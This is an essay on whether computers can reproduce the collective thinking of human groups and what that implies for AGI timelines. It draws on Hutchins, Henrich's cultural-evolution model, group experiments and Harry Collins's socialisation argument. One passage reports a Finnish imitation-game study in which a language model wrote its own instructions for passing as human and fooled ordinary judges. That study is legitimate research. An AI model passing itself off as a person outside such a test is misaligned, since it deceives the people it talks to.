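# Can computers emulate the collective thinking of human groups, and what does the answer imply for AGI timelines?

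## The argument from group intelligence, and three meanings of emulation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work. People disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they define it differently. The survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), for instance, includes a degree of self-awareness in its definition, which many others leave out. Much of the debate concerns language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then, in most cases, trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. A language model that acts over many steps, with tools and a memory, is an agent, and several agents that exchange messages form a multi-agent system. People who expect AGI soon often rely on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, its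 training data or the computing power used to train it. The usual form is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the prediction error by roughly the same fraction.

Some sceptics think such curves track the wrong quantity. They think human intelligence belongs more to groups and cultures than to single brains, so a computer that beats a person on a test has matched only a fragment of it. They are referring to collective cognition, which is the remembering, inferring, deciding or inventing that a group does through communication, division of labour and shared tools. Some of them also think computers cannot reproduce this, and conclude that AGI is decades away or impossible.

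The premise is older than today's models, and not everyone who accepts it reaches that conclusion. In *Among The Machines, Not Within The Machines*, a short essay for the website Edge, the science writer Ridley (2015) points out that thousands of people contribute to making a pencil, but none of them knows how to make one. He credits exchange and specialisation with transforming humanity, and thinks no change inside people's heads was needed. Neanderthals had huge brains but, in his account, lived largely autonomous lives and stayed hunter-gatherers to the end. From this he inferred that machine intelligence would arise in networks of machines. He already counted the internet as the true machine intelligence, and nowhere in the essay does he describe machine intelligence as a distant prospect.

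Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who all have posts at Google, make the same inference with newer material in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that human intelligence is already collective, so AI will grow through societies of agents and through mixed groups of people and machines. A blog essay, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), objects that groups also have mechanisms of stupidity, and cites diminishing returns in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence does not scale. This is a fair objection to Ridley's optimism, but it does not support the pessimist's case, because if groups add little, a machine has less to reproduce.

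In *A Cultural Context*, the linguist Daniel Everett (2015) answered the same Edge question much more sceptically. He described human thinking as emerging from body, emotions, culture and brain together. People learn to reason inside a culture, by which he means a system of ranked values, structured knowledge and social roles. Much of what they learn there is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words. "There is no computer with cousins and opinions about them," he wrote. He also wrote that no computer can learn a human language, which now looks wrong, at least as a claim about performance. A writer for Quanta Magazine (2025) argued that the fact that language models work at all proves that something resembling language learning can happen without specialised machinery. Everett could reply that a program can translate English into Mandarin and still speak neither, so fluent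 output does not show whether the program understands meaning. He conceded at the end of his essay that AI might one day recreate bodies, emotions, social roles and values, but he gave no date.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), a linguist and a biologist at the University of Western Australia, give the fullest recent version of this argument in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*. They argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, and that comparing AI with it is a category error. They point out that science depends on shared methods, peer review and institutions, and that language took thousands of years of interaction to refine. AI systems, they say, process information in isolation. They consider talk of AI surpassing humans to be hype until machines can take part in collective cognition, and see "no evidence they can". They give no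 date for this either.

The words "in isolation" no longer describe every system. Some agents exchange messages, as on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Evans and colleagues cite. But exchanging messages does not make a group intelligent, and agents that never read one another's output are still working separately. *Superminds Test* (2026) uses a minimal definition: let f₁ to fₙ be the results that n agents reach alone, and g the result they reach together under some arrangement for interacting. Collective intelligence is present when g > max(f₁, …, fₙ), meaning the group does better than its best member. This definition leaves open how the group reaches its result, and the sceptical argument depends on explaining that.

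### A navigation team at work

In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) argues that a group can literally think. Hutchins, a researcher at a US Navy laboratory and an experienced yacht navigator, studied the navigation team on the bridge of a helicopter transport ship, which he gave the pseudonym *Palau*. He analysed the whole team as one cognitive and computational system.

Close to land, the team fixes the ship's position by taking bearings, the compass directions from the ship to known landmarks. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe the cycle, which up to ten people usually repeat every three minutes. Two sailors called pelorus operators stand on opposite sides of the ship. At an announced moment, they sight three landmarks through a device that shows each landmark's bearing, and they read the bearings out over an intercom. A recorder on the bridge writes the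 bearings in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter sets each bearing on a protractor-like tool called a hoey and draws a line on the chart. Meanwhile, another sailor measures the depth of the water, and the navigator and an assistant supervise and interpret.

The ship is at (x, y) and a landmark is at (a, b), with x and a measured eastward and y and b northward. A bearing θ, measured clockwise from north, places the ship on the line (a − x) cos θ = (b − y) sin θ. There are two unknowns, so two landmarks would be enough, and the third is a check. In practice the three lines enclose a small triangle, and a mistake in any bearing makes it larger.

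Nobody on the team computes the position alone, because the pelorus operators who sight the landmarks have no chart, and the plotter who has the chart takes no sightings. Seifert and Hutchins observed in *Learning from Error* that a bearing may be no more than three digits read off a scale to the sailor taking the sighting, while the plotter has to recover the direction those digits represent. They also found surprisingly high rates of error on the ships they visited, but the team caught virtually all the errors, so an observer who saw only its final output would not have suspected them. The accuracy was a property of the arrangement of people and tools rather than of any single member.

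The same researchers report that one person does all the navigation for most of a voyage, a fact that tends to be left out of the sceptical argument. The team takes over when the ship enters or leaves port, or is otherwise short of room to manoeuvre, because the work may then be too much for any individual. On civilian ships, according to *The American Practical Navigator*, a standard manual, the lone navigator must often take the bearings and plot them himself. He still depends on the people who surveyed his chart and devised his method, but he does not need them on the bridge.

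Hutchins is also hard to cite in support of a contrast between groups and computers. The sociologist Bruno Latour, reviewing the book alongside Keller and Bazerman, highlighted its last chapter, which suggests that computers are poor models of the individual mind but may be good descriptions of social and cultural systems. Button (1997), in *Book Review*, argued that computational models are as wrong about culture as they are about minds, and that Hutchins could drop the computational vocabulary without harming his description of the sailors. That may be true, but it would show only that the vocabulary is dispensable, not that no computation could do the team's work.

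### The argument in premises

Put together from its published pieces, the sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. Human-level intelligence is a property of groups.
2. A machine must therefore reproduce the process by which groups think and learn. Inheriting the products of that process is not enough.
3. Nobody will manage this for decades, or ever.
4. So AGI is decades away, or impossible.

None of the three Edge and newspaper-style pieces contains the whole argument. Ridley supplies premise 1 but then argues for the opposite conclusion. Everett comes close to premise 2 but allows that the obstacle might be overcome. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger accept the first two premises but support the third only with an absence of evidence. The "or ever" claim appears instead in works such as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which holds that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot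 adequately model the systems that would produce it.

"A property of groups" in premise 1 can mean that individuals get their intelligence from a group, as the solitary navigator got his training and charts, or that the group has abilities no member has, as the harbour team does. On the first reading, a machine needs whatever a person picks up through socialisation, which is acquiring a community's knowledge and judgement by living and being corrected within it. The sociologist Harry Collins has developed this argument furthest. On the second reading, the machine is compared with a whole organisation or civilisation, a far higher bar than most definitions of AGI set. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats human organisations as already superintelligent and places the machine equivalent after AGI, when many AGI agents coordinate.

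So what one writer calls human-level intelligence another may call superintelligence, and their forecasts can differ widely even when they agree about the machines. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" is not a fixed yardstick either, because people differ so much in culture, schooling and access to tools. At the other extreme from the sceptics, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in Nature in 2026 that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent machines already exist, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports.

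The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which rests on the difference between what a culture makes and how the culture makes it. The products of navigation include charts, compasses, the hoey and the written procedures. The process keeps those things in use and improves them. Seifert and Hutchins say that a navigation team has to produce its result and reproduce itself at the same time. Novices begin with the simplest job, gathering bearings, and move up towards the plotting table, so the person in a position to notice a mistake has usually done the job that caused it. When a major piece of equipment failed on the Palau, the team had to improvise a new division of the work. Over generations, this kind of training and improvisation produces cumulative culture, which is knowledge and skill that people pass on and improve until no individual could have invented it alone.

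A language model gets only the products of collective thinking that someone wrote down. Evans and colleagues regard that as a great deal, and see the models as the accumulated record of human culture turned into something that computes. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, by contrast, Bakshi (2026), a lawyer in New Delhi, accepts the scaling laws but argues that scaling alone cannot produce AGI, because general intelligence has collective preconditions, including the transmission of knowledge and the institutions around it. Yet Bakshi's working definition of general intelligence, a capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, is neutral about mechanism. Bakshi also concedes that humans are the only example available. That example can show that culture is one way to get general intelligence, but it is weak evidence that there is no other way. Bakshi's remedy is a rule that keeps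 only what any general intelligence would need, but applying the rule means relying on the same example.

### What "reproduce" might mean

Premises 2 and 3 both turn on the word "reproduce", and people use it, or "emulate", for three different achievements.

Emulating a system, in the strict sense, means reproducing its internal process closely enough that the same causes produce the same behaviour. An emulation of the harbour team would have a component for each sailor, pass the same messages in the same order, and go wrong for the same reasons. Without its third landmark, it should miss more errors, as the team on the ship would. Hutchins built something like this on a small scale to study how communication affects what a group can compute. He simulated communities of connectionist networks, which are simple networks of neuron-like units, and found that more communication is not always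 better. His model reproduced one mechanism and was far from an emulation of a team of sailors.

Behavioural simulation reproduces what people or groups do, usually statistically, without reproducing how they do it. A model fitted to years of the Palau's logbooks could generate plausible entries, with realistic delays and error rates, even if nothing in the model corresponded to a landmark or a plotter. Such a model might work very well on ordinary days but be useless when the compass fails. A digital twin, which is a language model given data about one real person to predict that person's answers, is also a behavioural simulation.

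Functional replacement is doing the cognitive work that a group does, by whatever process. A satellite receiver finds the ship's position without bearings, recorder or hoey. *Navigation Processes*, a chapter in a navigation manual, notes that crews shrink as such technology comes aboard, and that the remaining navigator comes to manage people and electronics. Satellite positioning is itself the work of enormous groups, but the receiver needs only what they made and does not repeat the process of making it. Its dependence on groups is a stronger objection when it comes to upkeep, because people still have to maintain the satellites and correct the charts. Since AGI is supposed to cover nearly all cognitive work, it would have to cover that work as well.

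If the argument is about emulation, premise 3 looks strong, because nobody has emulated even a village. But premise 2 is then doubtful, because AGI means matching what humans can do, which doesn't require the same inner workings. Everett compared AI and human thought to an Airbus and an eagle, which both fly but otherwise have little in common. He is right that we should not confuse the two, but someone forecasting when people would cross oceans by air did not need to predict when aircraft would work like birds.

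If "emulation" means behavioural simulation, premise 2 becomes odd. Predicting what a committee will decide is a different skill from doing the committee's job, and a faithful simulation of people will copy their mistakes. Plenty of research measures how well models imitate individuals and crowds, but it bears on AGI only indirectly, because a system could imitate people badly and still outperform them at their work.

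Under functional replacement, premise 2 is close to a truism, since a machine that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work must also do the work that humans do together. Premise 3 is then the one that lacks support. Cousins, bodies and social bonds are features of the human process, and a sceptic who relies on them has to name some cognitive work that cannot be done without them. Serious candidates include judgement that nobody has written down and the correction of shared knowledge. On the latter, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger warn that models trained on the output of other models will amplify errors that a human community would remove.

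The argument is most persuasive when a reader takes premise 2 to mean functional replacement and premise 3 to mean emulation. Both premises then look true, but the conclusion does not follow from them. For the conclusion to follow, the sceptic needs to add the premise that only the human process, or something very like it, can do the work. Whether that premise is true depends on what the process adds to human knowledge that its products leave out.

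## How human groups accumulate knowledge, and whether a machine must do the same

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that cumulative culture can grow even though everyone copies badly, an account often called the collective brain. Henrich (2004) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*.

Suppose each young person in a group learns to make fishing nets by imitating the best net-maker. Most end up worse than she is, because they can watch her hands but have to guess at the rest. A few end up better, through a lucky guess, a lucky mistake or an experiment that worked. The next generation imitates the best of those few, so the improvement spreads and later ones build on it. Nobody has to understand why the new net catches more fish. But the skill improves only if the gain from copying the best person exceeds the loss from copying her imperfectly.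 When it doesn't, the skill decays, even if the learners are as clever as their grandparents. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd called this a "treadmill of cultural loss", a phrase that Read (2016) takes up.

Henrich accepts that people think for themselves. He argues that within a few generations they find the easy improvements through everyday experience and practical deduction, and that the remaining ones are hard for anyone to figure out. Much of the later improvement comes from luck and the occasional successful experiment, if other people notice and copy the result.

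### The model and a worked case

Let z be a person's skill and N the number of learners. Each learner copies the most skilled member of the previous generation, and the result is a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The curve peaks α below the skill of the person copied, so α is the typical loss in copying. β is the spread of the results around that peak.

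Two properties of the Gumbel distribution give the answer. Its mean lies εβ above its peak, where ε is a constant of about 0.577, and the best of N draws lies on average β ln N above the mean. So the best member of a generation is β ln N ahead of the average member, and the people who copy that best member fall short of him by α − εβ on average. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in mean skill per generation:

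Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Skill grows when N is larger than N* = e^(α/β − ε), and shrinks when N is smaller.

For a skill with α = 7 and β = 1, the threshold is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. With 1,000 learners, mean skill rises by about 0.48 per generation. With 308, it falls by about 0.69 per generation, and in Henrich's account it keeps falling until people settle for something easier to copy.

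Because N enters only through its logarithm, doubling the number of learners adds β ln 2, or about 0.69β, to the rate of change. Going from 500 to 1,000 learners adds as much as going from 5 million to 10 million. Better copying achieves the same benefit more efficiently. In the worked case, reducing the typical loss by a tenth, from 7 to 6.3, lowers the threshold from 616 to about 306, which helps about as much as doubling the population.

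Harder skills need more learners. A skill with α/β = 8 needs about 1,674 learners, nearly three times as many as a skill with a ratio of 7. If a population shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, people keep improving at the easier skill, though more slowly, but begin to lose the harder one.

A larger β, meaning a wider spread of results, helps skill grow, because if everyone makes the same mistake, the next generation has no better example to copy. If everyone copied perfectly, α and β would both be zero and skill would never change.

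Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians lost complex skills after rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. The peoples across the strait had almost all of those and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, barbed spears, nets and boomerangs. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen in layers from 4,000 years ago, and none from about 3,500 years ago on. Over the same period the stone tools became somewhat finer. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at contact, leaves out children, allows for men and women learning different skills, and arrives at 800 to 1,000 learners for any one craft. He argues that isolation pushed the number of learners, N, below the threshold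 for the harder skills but not for the easier ones.

Other archaeologists suggested that the Tasmanians had stopped needing the missing tools. In response, Henrich compares them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived on similar food in a climate at least as harsh. The Fuegians stayed in contact with larger populations to the north, and they made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven different tools.

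### Experiments on groups

Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* describes a 2013 laboratory experiment in which Maxime Derex and three colleagues varied the size of groups. They showed 366 male students a video of how to draw an arrowhead (the simple task) or a fishing net (the complex one), and randomly assigned them to groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. Over 15 trials, each student drew one of the two tools, and a computer calculated how much food the design would bring in. Between trials, the students saw what the other members of their group had earned and had 40 seconds to study a step-by-step procedure.

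Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, reports that larger groups had fewer losses and more improvements. By the last trial, nobody was still drawing the net in eight of the groups of two, five of the groups of four, two of the groups of eight and one of the groups of sixteen. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups did worse.

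They could disagree so completely because a large group has more chances that someone will draw the net. Derex estimated that a single player had an 80% probability of ending up with the arrowhead. If players acted independently, both members of a pair would do so with probability 0.8², or 64%, but all sixteen members of a large group would with probability 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. A large group can therefore preserve the net without making any of its members better at drawing it. Derex accepts this and replies that the theory expects group size to work mainly in this way. Individuals in larger groups were also somewhat more likely to draw the net, but that effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). So the experiment is decent evidence that larger groups are less likely to lose a skill, but weak evidence that they make individuals more skilful.

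More contact between people is not always better either. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016), players looked for a remedy against a virus by combining ingredients three at a time. There were 144 players in groups of six, according to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* The first six ingredients could be combined in 56 ways, two of which unlocked a new ingredient, A1 or B1. Using A1 led to A2 and then A3, and using B1 led to B2 and then B3. To get any further, a player needed both A3 and B3.

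Each player had 72 trials. In the fully connected groups, everyone saw all of the other five players' remedies after every trial. The partially connected groups were split into three pairs, and players saw only their partner's remedies, except that from the 36th trial a player occasionally visited another pair. Of the twelve fully connected groups, six found A3 and four found B3, but none found both. Seven of the twelve partially connected groups found both, and all seven then combined them.

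The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but they lost their lead because people copied success quickly. In almost 70% of cases, players took up a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. The whole group then followed one path and, on average, produced its best remedy after only 35 trials. The pairs were slower but explored different paths, so they had something to exchange when they met. Two of the groups split into pairs lost this advantage because their pairs started on different paths but all converged on one after the visits.

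Henrich's equation cannot show this effect because it measures skill on a single scale and does not represent combining two inventions. But Derex and Boyd made copying easy, so their small subgroups were unlikely to lose what they knew. Outside the laboratory, they expect some middle degree of contact to work best, and Derex, Perreault and Boyd reached the same conclusion with a model in *Divide and conquer* (2018). The best degree of contact also depends on the kind of problem. In an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, better-connected groups did better, but their players were searching a map on which they could jump to any point at any time without first making other discoveries.

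In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues tested whether some groups are generally more intelligent than others, as some people are. They gave a variety of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five, and found that groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. This collective intelligence factor was related to how well members read other people's emotions and how evenly they took turns to speak, but not strongly to the average intelligence of the members or that of the most intelligent one. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed the finding in 2017, after three studies with 312 people in which individual intelligence accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. If they are right, a small group's ability is mostly the ability of its members, and the sceptic cannot use this research to show that groups have an intelligence of their own.

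### The dispute over population size

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject both Henrich's model and his account of Tasmania. They doubt that people in small societies seek out the best performer to copy, since many ethnographers report that children there learn mainly from their parents. In simulations, the link between population size and skill disappears when people copy only a parent or whatever most others do. When people copy at random, the link holds only for a certain range of population sizes. They add that a community that loses its best net-makers could practise more.

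The defenders, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, point out that the 2004 paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If people copy the best performer a fraction p of the time and a parent otherwise, the equation becomes Δz̄ = p[−α + β(ε + ln N)]. Everything slows down, but the threshold stays the same for any p above zero. The simulation in which people copy only their parents is the special case p = 0. Aka foragers in central Africa, the defenders say, learn first from their parents and then from great hunters and prestigious shamans. They seem to me to have the better of this exchange

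, because the objection works only against a society in which nobody ever copies a better performer.

The critics have a stronger case on Tasmania. By their count, bone points are the only artefact that the Tasmanians demonstrably stopped making, and making one only requires breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians still wove baskets, built seaworthy bark canoes and performed a rich repertoire of songs and dances, all of which are harder to learn. The defenders deferred discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it.

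Vaesen and colleagues also counted eight studies that test population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools, and four found that complexity was associated only with environmental risk. Defenders of the theory object that most of these studies used census figures, whereas the theory concerns the number of people who share information, which may include neighbouring groups. This is a fair reading of the theory, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because archaeologists can rarely tell who learned from whom. However, a team led by one of the theory's critics (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits, even after allowing for the risk of food shortage.

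This dispute matters less to the argument about machines than its tone suggests. The critics propose factors such as specialisation and environmental risk in place of population size, and neither of these implies that people invent harpoons from scratch. Premise 1 of the sceptical argument, that human-level intelligence is a property of groups, therefore still holds if it means only that individuals owe much of their ability to the knowledge they inherit. The research does not establish how large a group has to be.

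Gabora (2013), in *Cultural Evolution as Distributed Computation*, disagrees with Henrich about where improvements come from. She thinks people produce few new ideas but produce them strategically, and that ideas change through thought and exchange instead of competing as copies. If so, progress depends less on the number of minds and more on the quality of thinking in each. This doesn't clearly favor machines, since Gabora regards the creative part of the process as largely non-algorithmic and proposes leaving it to human contributors.

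### Why a machine might not need the same process

Even if humans need cumulative culture, machines may not. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) explains why generalizing from humans to machines is doubtful. It derives the main features of human intelligence from three limits.

A person has less than a million hours of experience to learn from, so people have to learn quickly from few examples. Machines can learn from far more experience. Griffiths calculated that a person speaking without pause would need over 5,000 years to produce as much text as was used to train GPT-3, a language model released in 2020.

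Each person has only one brain to compute with, so people break problems into parts. The fastest human solvers of a Rubik's cube memorise routines, work through intermediate goals and take around 50 moves. A computer with a huge table of solutions needs at most 20 moves and no intermediate goals.

Human communication is limited because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths sees language, teaching, writing and scientific journals as ways around this limit, and cumulative culture as their combined result. Computers can transfer data or the results of learning directly. When a person dies, most of what they knew is lost, but little is lost when a machine is destroyed if it has already passed its data to another copy.

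Griffiths also describes culture as an algorithm. His example is the particle filter, a method for updating beliefs as evidence comes in. Let h be a hypothesis and d₁ to dₙ the observations so far. Bayes' rule then gives:

p(h | d₁, …, dₙ) ∝ p(dₙ | h) · p(h | d₁, …, dₙ₋₁)

A particle filter keeps a collection of hypotheses, weights each one by how well it explains the latest observation, and draws a new collection in which those with higher weights appear more often. In a society, each person holds one hypothesis, and the next generation tends to learn from the people whose hypotheses did best. Over time the population approximates a calculation that no member carries out. But a single computer can run the same procedure, so a process that is collective among humans need not be collective in a machine.

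Henrich's equation supports the same conclusion, if one stretches it beyond its intended use. The loss α exists because learners see only behaviour and have to reconstruct the skill behind it, whereas a program can be copied to another computer in full. If copies lose nothing on average, α equals εβ and the equation reduces to Δz̄ = β ln N, which is positive for any N above one. The N attempts could also come from one machine that keeps the best attempt, rather than from N people.

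Many of the other limits on how fast humans accumulate knowledge are biological too. People sleep, learn less easily as they age, die, and cannot run copies of themselves. They also had to build the first industrial civilisation without an earlier one to study. A machine can start from the knowledge people have already recorded.

A defender of the collective-brain view can reply that humans overtook other animals more by accumulating knowledge than by being clever. If so, a machine slightly cleverer than a person would be one more contributor to a civilisation of billions and would not quickly build a rival one. This is a reasonable argument about how abruptly machines could outpace humanity, but it is not an argument against AGI, because a human expert is also just one contributor.

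Griffiths accepts that machines sometimes face one or more of the three limits. Data are scarce in cosmology, and a program adapting to a new user must learn from a few examples. A space probe has little power and a slow connection to Earth, so it faces something close to the human combination of limits. He also expects human intelligence to remain distinctive. He therefore agrees with the sceptics that human and machine intelligence differ, but not that machine intelligence must be inferior.

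### What still has to happen in the world

Exact copying preserves knowledge but doesn't create any. With α and β both at zero, a million copies of a program contain no more knowledge than one. Progress needs variation and a way to tell which variant is better. Henrich assumed the second by letting every learner recognise the most skilled person. The particle filter likewise needs a new observation dₙ at every step.

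In some fields a computer can test ideas without a physical trial. The rules of Go determine who has won, so DeepMind's AlphaGo could gather several human lifetimes of experience from simulated games. But someone has to shoot an arrow to learn how well it flies, and a new crop variety takes a season to grow. Machines could run many such trials in parallel and share every result immediately, which human groups do slowly and badly. They could not shorten the growing season, though, and at first they would depend on human laboratories, farms and hospitals for most trials. How much this slows them down depends on how well simulation can replace real trials, which varies by field.

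Easy communication may also hold a group back. Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups got stuck because everyone adopted the best solution at once, and machines that share everything instantly could get stuck the same way. Designers can counter this by keeping several lines of work separate for a while, as the pairs in the experiment did. The separation has to be organised deliberately, but it doesn't require human culture.

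Trials are hardest to replace where judging success takes training. People can see for themselves whether a net catches fish, but they learn to judge whether a scientific result deserves belief, or whether a remark is tactful, from others who already can.

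## The argument that machines must be socialised

The sociologist Harry Collins has spent 45 years studying the physicists who look for gravitational waves, and he thinks people can learn that kind of judgement only by joining a community that already has it. He applied the idea to computers in his book *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018). He told Richards, who interviewed him for the British computing society BCS, that AI researchers are trying to reproduce the brain, but that human intelligence resides in society.

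Collins starts from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's description of the brain as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers with signals running up and down. Collins adds a top layer made up of the pattern recognisers in the brains of everyone in a person's social groups. People get the idea of a cricket bat from that layer. Someone from a society without cricket would see the same piece of wood but have no pattern to match it with.

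This is a metaphor rather than a description of anatomy, and it conflates learning a concept with using it. People need others to learn what a cricket bat is, but a cricketer alone on a desert island would still recognise one. The picture therefore supports a claim about where human abilities come from, but leaves open whether a machine could get the same abilities from what people have written.

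Collins thinks writing leaves too much out. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), by Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne, gives the example of a laser that many scientists tried to build from circuit diagrams. It needed a capacitor the size of a car battery. Most people naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and their lasers didn't work. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the top electrode. This made the laser work by shortening the connecting lead, which reduced its inductance. Nobody had to understand that to build a working laser, and the explanation reached print only later.

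Collins distinguishes relational tacit knowledge, which people could write down but haven't yet, from collective tacit knowledge, which people pick up by immersion in a society and adjust to each situation. Greeting someone depends on collective knowledge, because the same gesture can look hostile or mad in the wrong setting.

Collins bases his argument that machines must take part in society on his own work as a sociologist. Baum (2020) explains in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book, that sociologists often join the groups they study until they can make the same everyday judgements as the members. Collins did this so well that gravitational-wave physicists could not tell his written answers from a physicist's. He argues that a machine that only processes data about a society is stuck as an outside observer. But he passed as a physicist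 without doing the physics, which also shows how far language can take someone without practice. He calls this ability interactional expertise. The book considers whether a machine would need a human-like body, and notes that people with severe physical disabilities still become fluent.

Collins could not see how to build machines that take part in this way. He told Richards that people don't know how they manage to be so sensitive to context, and asked how they could then build machines that do it. This objection works well against programs whose rules must all be written down by a programmer, but less well against neural networks, which can learn abilities that their builders can't describe.

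### The tests Collins set

Collins gave his readers some tests to try on their own phones and computers. One uses the sentence "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too big" and the same sentence ending in "too small". Readers know that "it" is the trophy in the first and the suitcase in the second. The two nouns have different genders in French, so a translator has to choose the right pronoun. Google Translate used the one for the trophy both times. Researchers call such pairs Winograd schemas. Collins recalls a contest in New York built on them, at which AI companies either stayed away or did very badly.

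Language models have since met this marker. By 2019, those with extra training on such pairs were getting more than 90% of them right. Success on the trophy sentence itself now proves very little, because people have discussed it so often that the answer appears many times in the text models learn from.

Another test is to translate a phrase into a foreign language and back. "I field at short leg" describes where a cricketer stands. In the book, Google Translate returned it intact from Hindi and Afrikaans, whose speakers play cricket, but returned "I plant with short leg" from French and "I'm on short legs" from Chinese. Baum tried Chinese again in 2020 and got "I am in short leg field". Both attempts are older than today's language models, so they are poor evidence about translation now.

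The cricket test was also a doubtful marker of socialisation from the start. Baum, an American who does not know what a short leg is, immediately saw that the translation was wrong, because it had turned a verb into a noun. He could notice this from English grammar, without any experience of cricket. The test instead measured how badly translation software handled phrases that were rare in one of the two languages.

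Collins's most serious test is a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Baum agrees with Collins that the versions machines had passed by 2020 were too easy. A proper test would have highly skilled judges and give them plenty of time to ask about anything.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, came fairly close to this in Finland, using a method that Collins and his colleagues developed for comparing human groups. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because models have far less Finnish than English to learn from, and because everyday Finnish is very different from the formal written language. Each of the 36 participants questioned another participant and the model. There was no time limit, and the games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers had the model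 write its own instructions for passing as human, and told it to match the length of the human's answers.

They scored the judges with an identification ratio:

IR = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A ratio of 1 means every judge was right, and guessing would produce 0. In their final verdicts 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the ratio was 1/36, or about 0.03. The model passed by the standard the researchers set in advance. With so few games, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.30 to 0.36, so the study was too small to rule out that the judges had a modest ability to spot the machine.

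Judges cited colloquial Finnish as the mark of a human 23 times and were right only twice, although language had been the most reliable clue in earlier research with human impostors. Judges who instead looked for the known weaknesses of language models did better, with a ratio of 0.29, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The participants were volunteers from a university's database, and a panel of specialists might well have caught the model. The model has therefore passed Collins's test with ordinary judges, but perhaps not in the form he asked for.

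Text seems to teach less about having a body. In a pilot study reported in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025), rock climbers questioned ChatGPT-4, an older model. Its answers passed as a climber's on several subjects but not on bodily experience. Segersven and Mannila write in *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game* that its answers had the right jargon and facts but were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. Bodily clues did not help the Finnish judges, who were right no more often than wrong on the 14 occasions when they relied on signs of a body or physical surroundings. This doesn't show that newer models write about bodily experience as convincingly as people do, because 14 is a small sample and Finns in general are not climbers.

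Collins told Richards that the phone tests were "disenchantment devices", meant to stop people from being taken in by fluent machines. His thesis can still hold without the trophy and the cricket phrase as markers, and he has said much the same about later examples. The Turing test matters more to the thesis because, in Collins's own theory, fluency that insiders cannot tell from their own is the sign of successful socialisation. A machine that achieves such fluency from text alone is a counterexample to the claim that only taking part can produce it. The Finnish result is evidence against that claim, though not yet conclusive.

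### The missing childhood

Collins's view has changed considerably since 2018. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he says that language models come closer to reproducing socialisation than any earlier kind of AI, because they absorb human language instead of following rules extracted from experts. He now objects that their socialisation starts too late.

Collins divides human socialisation into stages. In the family, children learn to speak and acquire moral concepts. At school they learn to write and pick up some technical ideas, and in higher education or an apprenticeship they learn a specialism. A language model begins most of the way through the school stage, and everything it absorbs comes from the internet. Collins speculates (his word) that a baby gets its first idea of truth from adults who call the same object by the same name every time. Research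 teams work in a similar way, because they are small, trusting and careful about whom they let in. The internet, by contrast, contains opinions of every kind, with nothing to show which come from cranks.

Collins uses this to explain why models make things up. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One had an error in the title and the wrong date, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered versions of books by other people.

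One objection is that the model fabricated because it has no understanding, and that its lack of a childhood is irrelevant. Collins replies with a thought experiment about a conscious newborn that can miraculously read. He argues that, with the internet but no family, this child too would form no stable picture of the world. He may be right, but nobody has raised such a child, so the thought experiment illustrates his theory but doesn't test it.

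Developers already supply part of the socialisation that Collins says machines lack. After the initial training, people rank a model's answers and label toxic text, and the developers use those judgements to adjust the model. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation and compares the programmers to surrogate parents. He considers it unreliable, and objects that a few wealthy companies decide what it should contain. Still, it gives models the correction that forms half of socialisation, even if they miss the other half, which is life in a community.

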